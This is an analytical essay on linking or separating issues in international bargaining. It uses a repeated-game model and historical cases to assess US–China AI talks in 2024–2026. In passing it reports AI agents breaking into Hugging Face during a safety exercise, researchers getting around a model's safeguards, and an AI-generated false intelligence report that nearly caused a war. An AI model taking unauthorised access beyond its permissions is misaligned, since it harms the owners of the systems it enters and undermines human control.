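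A small example shows how this works, and how it can fail. Two states cooperate on issues A and B. A state that cheats on either makes a one-time gain and then loses 1 in every later round, because cooperation on that issue has ended. The gain is 3 on A and 1 on B. Economists call δ, the weight a state puts on the next round, the *discount factor*. The later losses on one issue add up to

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

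A state therefore keeps its word on A only if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 3, which means δ must be at least 0.75. On B, δ must be at least 0.5. Suppose instead that any breach ends cooperation on both issues. A state that cheats might as well cheat on both at once, gaining 4 and then losing 2 in every later round. It keeps its word if 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 4, so δ must be at least 2/3.

| Discount factor | Issues kept apart | Issues linked |
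|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Neither survives | Neither survives |
| From 0.5 to 2/3 | Only B survives | Neither survives |
| From 2/3 to 0.75 | Only B survives | Both survive |
| 0.75 and above | Both survive | Both survive |

At 0.7, the future losses are worth about 2.33 on each issue. That is 1.33 more than B needs and 0.67 less than A needs, so the surplus covers the deficit and linkage sustains cooperation on A, which would fail alone. At 0.6, the losses are worth only 1.5 on each issue. B has 0.5 to spare, but A is short by 1.5, so linkage ends the cooperation on B that would have survived alone.

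People seem to behave somewhat like this in experiments. *Multigame Contact and Cooperation* reports that people who played two repeated games with the same partner often linked their strategies. This made them more likely to cooperate in both games but less likely to cooperate in only one. On average, they cooperated no more than people who played each game with a different partner.

Some economists are more optimistic about linkage. *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) presents a model in which a rule that forbids governments to link issues can only do harm. That's consistent with the example, because governments that are allowed but not required to link issues can leave A out when the discount factor is 0.6. Linkage does damage when they can't leave A out, perhaps because one side insists on the connection or because a legislature treats every dispute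 with the rival as one dispute.

McGinnis calls cooperation of this kind "often very brittle", since adding or dropping an issue may destroy it. In the example, suppose δ is 0.7, so that linkage just saves cooperation on A, but in each round there is also some chance that an unrelated quarrel will end cooperation on A, and therefore on B as well. A cheat now has less to lose, because the deal might have collapsed anyway. If the chance is 5%, the effective discount factor is 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665, which is slightly below the 2/3 needed to sustain the linked deal. Cooperation then fails on both issues, although it would have survived on B if B had not been linked to A.

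This may be one reason why governments mostly "ringfence" issues in separate agreements, as Vaaßen observes, even though the theoretical literature largely favours linking them. In Vaaßen's model, linkage becomes relatively less likely when shocks hit several countries at once.

### Offers of trade in European alliance talks

It is hard to test whether linkage works, because archives and databases contain many treaties that states signed but few records of those they didn't. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, searched diplomatic histories for failed European alliance negotiations and combined them with an existing database of successful ones. He then compared negotiations from 1860 to 1945 that included an offer of trade concessions with similar negotiations that didn't.

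Alliances and trade are a good test of whether linking issues helps states reach agreement, because states usually negotiate the two separately. A trade offer made during talks about a military alliance was therefore probably added to secure a deal. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports that such offers raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

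That is a large effect, but it rests on few cases. His wider dataset, which begins in 1815, has 308 negotiations, of which 127 failed. Only 20 included a recorded economic offer, and only 12 of those were about trade. Historians may also have been less likely to record an offer if the talks failed. If so, Poast calculates that the true effect could be no more than 23 points under fairly weak assumptions. He could also match negotiations only on features he could observe, so he can't rule out that diplomats made their offers mainly when they sensed a deal was close.

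The result also depends on the period. When Poast made a similar comparison for 1815 to 1859, trade offers lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points, though he advises great caution because the sample is so small. He plausibly explains that before Britain and France signed a free-trade treaty in 1860, many European governments saw little value in freer trade and suspected Britain's motives for promoting it, so a trade concession gave them little reason to agree.

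Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, later asked whether states kept linked agreements. He studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals and are dangerous to defend. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those in other alliances, and their allies took advantage of them less often.

This is decent evidence that a sweetener can help, but the states in these talks were considering fighting on the same side, while the United States and China would be negotiating limits on each other. Poast's cases also mostly concern rewards, whereas rivals often link issues by threatening to withdraw something. The Cold War is a closer comparison for that kind of threat, though it offers only a few famous episodes and no control group.

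### Linkage between the superpowers

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the Soviet Union was ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and calming the Middle East, and hoped to get it by delaying the arms talks. In February, Nixon told his senior officials that the Soviet Union could not expect cooperation in one area while it exploited tension in another. The talks still began that November, although there was no settlement in Vietnam.

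The policy seemed to work best in May 1972, but the episode is at least as good an example of the opposite policy. Two weeks before a summit in Moscow, Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. American bombs had hit Soviet merchant ships there in April. The Soviet leaders held the summit anyway and signed the first agreements limiting strategic missiles and missile defences. Supporters of linkage could say that Moscow had come to value good relations with Washington more than North Vietnam. But the agreements survived only because the Soviets refused to link them to the war.

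Kissinger also found that he could not control who linked issues. He and Nixon had promised the Soviet Union normal trading terms as part of the improved relationship. But Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which Kissinger opposed and which made those terms depend on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. The amendment became law in January 1975, and Moscow rejected the trade agreement that month. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. The decline had begun before the law passed, so the amendment was not its only cause, but it did not produce the exchange of trading terms for emigration that its supporters wanted.

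SALT II, the second treaty limiting strategic weapons, shows how an unrelated dispute can hold up an agreement. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. That autumn the Senate's debate stalled over a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which turned out to have been there for years. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. The Senate never voted on it. The treaty's limits on missiles were no worse for American security in January than they had been in June, though it already had powerful opponents and might have failed without the invasion.

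Both governments nevertheless kept broadly to the limits until 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded them. The rules therefore stayed separate for about six years after separate bargaining had ended, partly because each government could check most of what mattered by satellite. An AI agreement that relied on inspectors would be more fragile, since either side could quickly end the inspections.

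The 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles is the best case for separating linked issues. In January 1985 the superpowers agreed to negotiate over strategic missiles, intermediate-range missiles and space weapons in relation to one another. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe and make deep cuts in strategic ones. Gorbachev would accept the cuts only if Reagan confined his missile defence research to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

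In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued at a forum in Moscow for separating the issues in the package. At the end of that month Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed it in December. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Cuts to strategic weapons remained tied to missile defence until 1989, and the two sides did not sign a treaty on them until July 1991.

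Strategic weapons were also harder to negotiate over, so the link to missile defence explains only part of the difference. Gorbachev gave up some leverage over Reagan's missile defence programme, but that leverage had not won him anything. He could separate the intermediate-range missiles because removing them made sense for the Soviet Union whatever happened to the programme, since the American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

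### When the shared danger is better handled alone

Whether linkage would help an agreement on frontier AI depends mainly on whether frontier restraint is more like issue A or issue B in the repeated game. If racing is very tempting, restraint needs the added threat of losing cooperation on other issues. If both governments are already frightened enough to hold back, linking restraint to a more tempting issue could help sustain cooperation on that issue, but it would put restraint at risk.

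The case for separate bargaining depends largely on the size of the spillover, *g*. In the earlier payoff example, restraint does not need a link to trade if *g* is below 5. Between 5 and 10, the states need reassurance, which monitoring can provide. The case for separate bargaining becomes much weaker only above 10, where reassurance is not enough.

Separate bargaining is also safer if cooperation on the other issue is likely to break down. In the repeated game, a 5% chance of a quarrel in each round was enough to undo the benefit of linking. Tariffs and export controls change more often than that, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the rival. A safety agreement tied to them would be vulnerable to elections and lobbying in both countries, as well as to disagreements about AI.

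Retaliation is another difficulty. A government that punishes a breach on tariffs by raising its own tariffs can lower them again later. If it punishes the breach by resuming dangerous AI development, it also endangers itself. With *g* at 4, a state that starts racing alone lowers its rival's payoff from 0 to −14, but its own falls to −6. The rival may well doubt that it would do this. If the state does carry out the threat, it may be unable to undo the result, rather like Stein's hostage-taker.

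Tying issues together also encourages bluffing. In the package above, China needed a concession on chips because monitoring left it 2 worse off. Suppose monitoring was instead worth 3 to China, because it too feared an accident. China would then gain from signing the monitoring agreement alone. But if it could persuade the Americans that monitoring was a burden, it would get the chips as well and end up with 9. A government that expects concessions in return for safety measures therefore has a reason to hide how worried it is. If both sides believe that neither will make such concessions, that reason disappears and they can exchange evidence about the danger much more honestly. The link between issues also limits Trager's point, since the government that reveals the greater fear may be asked for larger concessions.

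Negotiating AI safety separately from military and economic issues is safer if both sides would keep a safety agreement for its own sake and the rest of their relationship is less stable than that agreement. But one government cannot keep the issues separate on its own, because its rival can always declare them linked. The two governments would need a credible way to commit to keeping them separate.

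Spagnolo's model suggests a reason to keep some issues separate. Issues are *complements* when a state gains more by cheating on both at once than it would by cheating on each separately. Frontier training and military AI could easily be complements, because a state that secretly trained a better model would gain more from it by also breaking limits on military use. Spagnolo finds that linking such issues can harm cooperation if it prevents governments from delegating them to independent agencies that would not cheat at the same time. The two governments might therefore give frontier safety to technical bodies with their own mandates and budgets, which could keep meeting even if trade negotiators walked out. However, neither government seems likely to give such a body enough independence, particularly on a matter so close to national security.

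### When one side needs payment

The argument for separate talks depends on both governments fearing the danger. If one of them doesn't, a separate agreement offers it very little, and talks limited to that danger may end without an agreement.

In the earlier case, a cautious government faces a sceptical one with a *g* of 7. The sceptic sees only a 2% risk in racing alone, so if the cautious government holds back, the sceptic expects to gain 7 − 2, or 5, by racing. It would therefore hold back in return for a concession worth 5 on some other issue, provided that the concession is withdrawn if it races. The cautious government expects to lose 15 if both race, so giving up 5 to prevent that would leave it 10 better off.

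Concern about relative gains increases the payment needed, but doesn't necessarily rule out a deal. If both governments have a *k* of one half in Grieco's formula, the sceptic needs a payment of 6. The cautious government then loses 6 and falls 12 behind its rival. At this *k*, the gap counts as a further loss of 6, for a total of 12, which is still better than losing 15. At a higher *k* or a larger *g*, the payment needed could easily exceed what the cautious government would be willing to give.

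The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. China and India did not join at first, because they saw little reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover the cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The fund and the trade restrictions were both tied to the ozone problem itself, so the agreement did not depend on how well the countries got along on other issues.

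Trade penalties are less certain to work when they are broader. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) note that cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free riding than cooperation on something like climate change. They find that linking the two produces, at best, a coordination game. Countries may still settle on the worse outcome, because each will choose the better one only if it expects the others to do the same.

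A package deal can also win support at home. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) finds that in American negotiations with Japan and the European Union, linking farm trade to other issues helped overcome domestic resistance to opening agricultural markets, because more people stood to gain from a deal. By the same reasoning, an American chip company hoping to win back Chinese customers might lobby for a safety agreement it would otherwise ignore. Davis also finds that international institutions made such linkages more credible, but the United States and China have no comparable institution for AI.

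Advanced chips are the concession China most obviously wants from the United States, but they would also increase China's ability to race, and the United States could not take them back after a breach. In the terms of the example, providing them might raise *g* and so increase the compensation needed for restraint. Lower tariffs would be a safer concession because the United States could restore them. The United States could also supply computing power through data centres outside China and cut off access if China broke the agreement, though China might dislike that dependence.

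## What US-China talks on AI show

The United States had hoped to keep climate cooperation separate from its other disputes with China. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected that approach in September 2021, when he warned the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not stay an oasis for long if the rest of the relationship turned into a desert. Within a year China acted on the warning.

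Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on August 2 and 3, 2022. China claims the island and objects to any official contact with it. On August 5 China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including drug trafficking and climate change. The climate talks resumed in November, after President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Bali, even though the United States had in the meantime imposed its first sweeping controls on sales of advanced chips to China.

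Military contacts took longer to recover, although one of their main purposes is to prevent accidents. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the two countries' defence chiefs. High-level military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met again in California that November.

When Beijing suspended talks, it seems to have picked subjects that Washington was keener to discuss. A government loses little by suspending talks that its rival wants more than it does. If that was Beijing's reasoning, talks on AI are most at risk when one side is visibly more worried than the other.

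### Geneva and Lima

In California, Biden and Xi also agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, even though Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods that same day. There was never a second meeting.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead describes the American team as generalists from the State Department and the National Security Council. Neither account puts the people who test frontier models at the centre of the talks.

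China attended the Geneva meeting on AI safety and afterwards publicly objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, including the chip controls. It did not make the removal of those controls a condition for meeting. The evidence from Geneva therefore does not support accounts that China refused to discuss safety at all while the controls stood.

Two months later, China did suspend talks meant to reduce a shared danger. On July 17, 2024, it halted discussions on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation because the United States was still selling arms to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, the previous November. The State Department complained that China was following Russia, which had also refused to discuss arms control while other disputes continued.

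Yet in Lima that November, with the nuclear talks still suspended, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government thought the policy was sensible for its own reasons, so neither's restraint depended on the other's, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. The statement also created no meetings or inspections that either side could suspend. In December the United States tightened its chip controls again and China banned exports of three minerals to the United States, but neither withdrew the statement.

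The statement's effect is harder to judge. Neither government had announced a plan to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, so both could promise not to without giving anything up. The statement also doesn't cover AI systems that supply information to the person who decides, and human control over the decision is a weaker safeguard if that information is wrong. According to an article in War on the Rocks (2026), a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran.

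The Geneva channel had survived American tariffs, but it ended when the Trump administration took office in January 2025. According to Asia Society, it lapsed because it had depended on diplomats and White House staff, and no agency with authority over frontier models was there to continue it. Any arrangement meant to last for years has to withstand changes of US administration as well as Chinese retaliation.

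### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two governments went more than two years without another official conversation about AI. MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to April 7, 2026, when Anthropic revealed its Mythos model's hacking abilities. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Beijing now knew that an American company had a model that could probably break into Chinese networks, and that no Chinese institution could examine it.

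In May, President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, though the two sides described it somewhat differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed a dialogue between governments but did not describe so narrow a purpose. Asia Society noted that Beijing had presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement.

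The following months were full of disputes about the same technology:

- On June 12 the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with added safeguards that the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use altogether. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.
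- In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier. White House officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and Bessent floated sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards.
- A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using it.

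The June order was unusual because it applied to friendly countries as well as to China. It came after researchers had shown that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Washington had previously restricted the chips that China could buy, but this order created a new kind of technology control by restricting who could use a finished American model. MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they would keep access off the agenda. They quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States.

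Xiao worried that such exchanges would undermine the dialogue before it began. They did not, although neither government was conciliatory in early September. On September 8, Bessent dismissed a pause in AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." At about the same time, a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, set out two principles for talks: the two governments should distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition, and Washington should show that any rules would also bind its own companies.

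The first principle is close to the distinction between the frontier and near-term contests. It is also a bargaining position, because each government will want to draw the line where its rival gives up more. Washington could call Chinese open-weight models a security threat, and Beijing could dismiss that as an attempt to hold back a competitor. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, argued that the two governments should still start from that distinction and agree on a narrow definition of a serious threat. It also argued that much of the second principle was already being met, since American models faced more official restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones.

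Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York before Xi's visit to Washington later that month. The White House then announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement still called the technology AI and added that it must remain under human control.

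The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for these talks. The governments agreed on one of these, an incident channel. They promised another meeting, but not a working group on slowing AI development. They did not define what counts as a serious threat from frontier AI or promise to publish research on keeping it under control. The presidents did not issue a joint statement on loss of control, and the two governments published their own accounts instead.

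### A hotline without agreed triggers

The September announcement did not settle what the incident channel was for. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other.

In July, during a safety exercise, hundreds of AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Triolo told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought that news of anything affecting nuclear command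 systems should reach both leaders quickly.

These answers imply very different channels. Under Triolo's trigger, the two governments might be in touch fairly often, and officials would get practice at telling a fault from an attack. Under Chan's, they might go a year without using the channel and then need it in a crisis. Triolo also says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, since a government can't warn its rival about an accident it doesn't know about.

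A warning also has to be believable. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network and Washington reported it as an accident, Beijing would have reason for doubt, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same thing. To convince Beijing, Washington might have to explain what the agent was built to do and how it got in, and having to disclose such details is what makes safety cooperation risky. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

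War on the Rocks classes the September results as *confidence-building measures*, voluntary arrangements that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. The best-known precedent is the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963, which American presidents used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. It led to permanent risk-reduction centres in 1987, and in 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. So a channel can last through very bad relations and gain new uses. But such measures are easy to abandon because nobody enforces them. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under one of the main European agreements.

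### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue so far, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. A direct channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

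Bessent did not claim that this would end the competition. "We should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China," he said (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The speech covered AI alongside tariff cuts, soybean purchases and a new board for investment disputes.

Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power they were not allowed to buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese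 account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI.

Trump sounded much less interested in rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that people had to watch it carefully. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions in its headline.

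On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it from the same interview, one that humans should be involved in *any* military decisions that AI makes and another that no *major* military operation should be launched without a human being involved.

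The broader version would rule out a drone that chooses its own targets after losing its radio link, while the narrower one would allow it if a person had ordered the attack. The narrower version would also allow an AI system to plan the whole operation, as long as a general gave the final approval. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

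VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons at least gave both governments the same wording, but for Shenzhen the public has only Bessent's recollection and Xi's general remarks about human control. The two presidents may well have agreed on something, but Chinese and American generals could sincerely disagree about what it was.

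Bessent also said that requiring a human in major military operations had nothing to do with competition, and that the rivalry would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These positions are compatible because the agreement does not limit how good anyone's models can become.

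### Which disputes stopped the talks

The table sets each episode beside the most relevant trouble elsewhere in the relationship.

| Date | Elsewhere in the relationship | Talks or statements on shared risks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pelosi visits Taiwan | China suspends climate talks until November |
| May 2024 | New American tariffs on the day of the meeting | The Geneva meeting on AI goes ahead |
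| July 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | China suspends nuclear arms-control talks |
| November 2024 | Nuclear talks still suspended | Both presidents affirm human control of nuclear use |
| January 2025 | New American administration | The Geneva channel lapses |
| June–September 2026 | Curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's models; threats of sanctions | The governments agree on a dialogue and an incident channel |
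| November 2026 | New chip rules three days before the meeting | The presidents meet, and Bessent reports an understanding on military AI |

China suspended talks twice, both times over Taiwan. None of the technology or tariff disputes in the table stopped a planned meeting, although some were very serious. This suggests that chip controls are less of an obstacle to risk talks than people often assume, while an American arms sale to Taiwan or another high-level visit there might still end the talks. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, and Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence.

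The pattern rests on seven episodes, two of which are not about AI. The table includes meetings that took place or broke down, but not those that officials never arranged. Mistrust over chips may have been one reason there was no second meeting in 2024.

The calm of November 2026 may also have had little to do with AI. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that Chinese officials believed divisions in the Trump administration were driving the new chip rules. That gave them good reason to stay on friendly terms with Trump himself. If Beijing had cancelled the meeting, it would have lost its best chance of softening the rules.

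That makes it doubtful that the AI talks are separate from the trade talks. Trump put Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations, and Asia Society says the AI dialogue grew out of them. Bessent can therefore discuss tariffs and AI incidents with the same Chinese counterpart. This probably protects the AI talks for now, because both governments want the trade truce to continue. But it could endanger them if the truce, which runs until January 10, 2027, broke down.

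Technical bodies with their own mandates might sustain the dialogue independently, but neither country has one ready. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people with power are not the ones who know how to test frontier models. The US government's main experts on model testing work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which cannot block a model's release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, so Chinese scientists who came to compare testing methods would be dealing with a branch of the department that writes the controls meant to deny their country chips.

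### What chips are traded for

The two governments bargain over chip controls, but so far they have mostly traded them against other economic measures. In the truce of autumn 2025, China suspended its new controls on rare earths, while the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China also suspended, until late November 2026, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. After the new chip rules of November 16, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter.

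Both governments can easily reverse these measures, and neither had to threaten to make AI more dangerous.

Some American concessions on chips have proved less valuable than they looked. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under licence, and as of November 2026 it was still the most advanced chip Chinese customers could buy. Bessent said they were ordering very few because China wanted to develop its own chips. If so, offering more H200 licences would do little to persuade China to show restraint on frontier AI.

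Access to rented computing power looked like a more promising concession because Washington could cut it off after a breach, but the November rules blocked much of that access. In principle, Washington could still offer to restore it in return for safety commitments. But Congress was considering tougher limits on remote access, and a president who restored it to get an AI agreement would be accused of giving up a technological lead in exchange for a promise.

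Most Americans who want a dialogue on AI risk would leave chips out of it. MacCarthy and Schonander reject any deal that gives China better chips in return for limits on its open-weight models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, also wants to keep export controls out of the talks, and thinks tighter controls need not prevent cooperation on safety. The record mostly supports him on the second point, but it doesn't show that China would accept limits on its own AI under those terms.

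### How much to ask of the dialogue

McGuire wants AI safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and, to a modest degree, American capabilities. This comes closest to a limit on frontier competition. But he also wants to use export controls to keep the largest possible lead over China, so China would have to accept limits while Washington worked to keep it behind. China might agree if it were afraid enough of losing control of AI. Otherwise it would expect something in return, and McGuire's plan rules out the most obvious concession, looser export controls. After the September summit, he told a panel that the results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thinks China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up.

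Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism that would also define red lines on matters such as cyber operations, biological weapons and model theft. By November, the governments had announced a channel that could be part of such a mechanism, but no red lines.

MacCarthy and Schonander think both men ask too much at this stage. They want regular meetings where experts share how they assess and reduce a few specific risks, with no concessions on either side. They adopt Matt Sheehan's idea of parallel action, in which each country takes a precaution because it thinks it's worthwhile, whether or not the other follows. Red lines might come later, once there is more trust.

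Parallel action suits many precautions. For example, both countries would want to stop their hospitals' AI systems from giving wrong advice, whatever the other did. But parallel action is a poor way to get a limit on frontier development unless the spillover is small. In the worked example, a government with a *g* between 5 and 10 will hold back only if its rival does too. The proposed talks could help by making each side less suspicious, but the proposal rules out the conditional promise that such a government would need. It is a sensible plan for keeping a dialogue going, but by design, it leaves the hardest problem for later.

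In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject limits altogether. They argue that China likes AI arms control for two reasons. It would cheat, because the Communist Party can let Chinese companies ignore rules that American courts would enforce. It is also behind in frontier models and the chips that run them, so slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up would help it. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in the Cold War as precedents. They also warn that Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, helped some countries towards a bomb. (That last comparison comes from a part of the article that Claude largely wrote, as a footnote discloses.)

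Dodge and Hochberg are right that a limit tends to favour whoever is behind, and MIRI's draft treaty accepts this. They are less convincing about what China intends. China could cheat more easily than the United States, which is a strong argument for inspections or for refusing a deal that nobody can check, but it isn't evidence that China has decided to cheat. Their case also has little force against the talks that took place in 2026. An alert about a runaway AI agent gives China no head start, and a shared understanding that humans should approve major military operations would not slow anyone's training runs.

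China's public position on limiting frontier training has been guarded. One might expect it to press harder for a joint limit if it saw arms control mainly as a way to slow American companies. Xi asks for AI that is "secure and controllable", while China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the commanding heights of science and technology. The Center for American Progress cites a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possible regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is the closest China comes to offering limits in the 2026 record, but the proposal gives no threshold or method of verification. Xiao concedes that Beijing has not yet set out a clear agenda or objectives for the dialogue.

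Xiao advises starting with misuse by non-state groups, where the two governments' interests overlap most. They might agree on kinds of infrastructure that nobody should attack with AI, and name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Xiao also asks that neither side impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington did so in November. The meeting still took place, but it produced only an unwritten understanding, so Xiao could fairly reply that holding a meeting is not the same as making real progress.

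Chinese officials have some reason to suspect American motives too. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who defends the talks as a way to see where China's AI is going. Without them, she says, the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument for winning over American hawks, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to say as little as possible in the talks.

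The Center for American Progress thinks self-interest could be enough without trust. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The Party's leaders probably think that an American company under pressure from investors is more likely than a Chinese one to release such a system. If so, they want to know how American companies control their models, and would gain from an American briefing on the Hugging Face incident. But China can want to know about American precautions without committing to slow its own companies.

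Bessent's argument against a pause seems to be that of a player in a stag hunt, who would cooperate if the other side did. If so, Chinese cooperation could change American policy, as the Center for American Progress hopes. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen are a reason for doubt, because he opposed regulation that might "control or stifle" the technology without saying that he would accept it if China did. If he thinks restraint is a mistake whatever China does, Chinese cooperation would not address his objection.

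As of late November 2026, the two governments had kept a channel for talks open, promised to warn each other of serious incidents and said that humans should remain in control. None of this limits the size of a training run, the abilities of a new model or the speed at which AI systems take over AI research, which is a large part of why these commitments have been so easy to keep. A government gives up almost nothing in the near-term contest by attending a meeting or endorsing human control, so its domestic rivals have little reason to object and its companies have nothing to lobby against. A proposal that would delay an American or Chinese model would be a much better test of whether the two governments can bargain over shared risks separately from their competition, but neither has made one.
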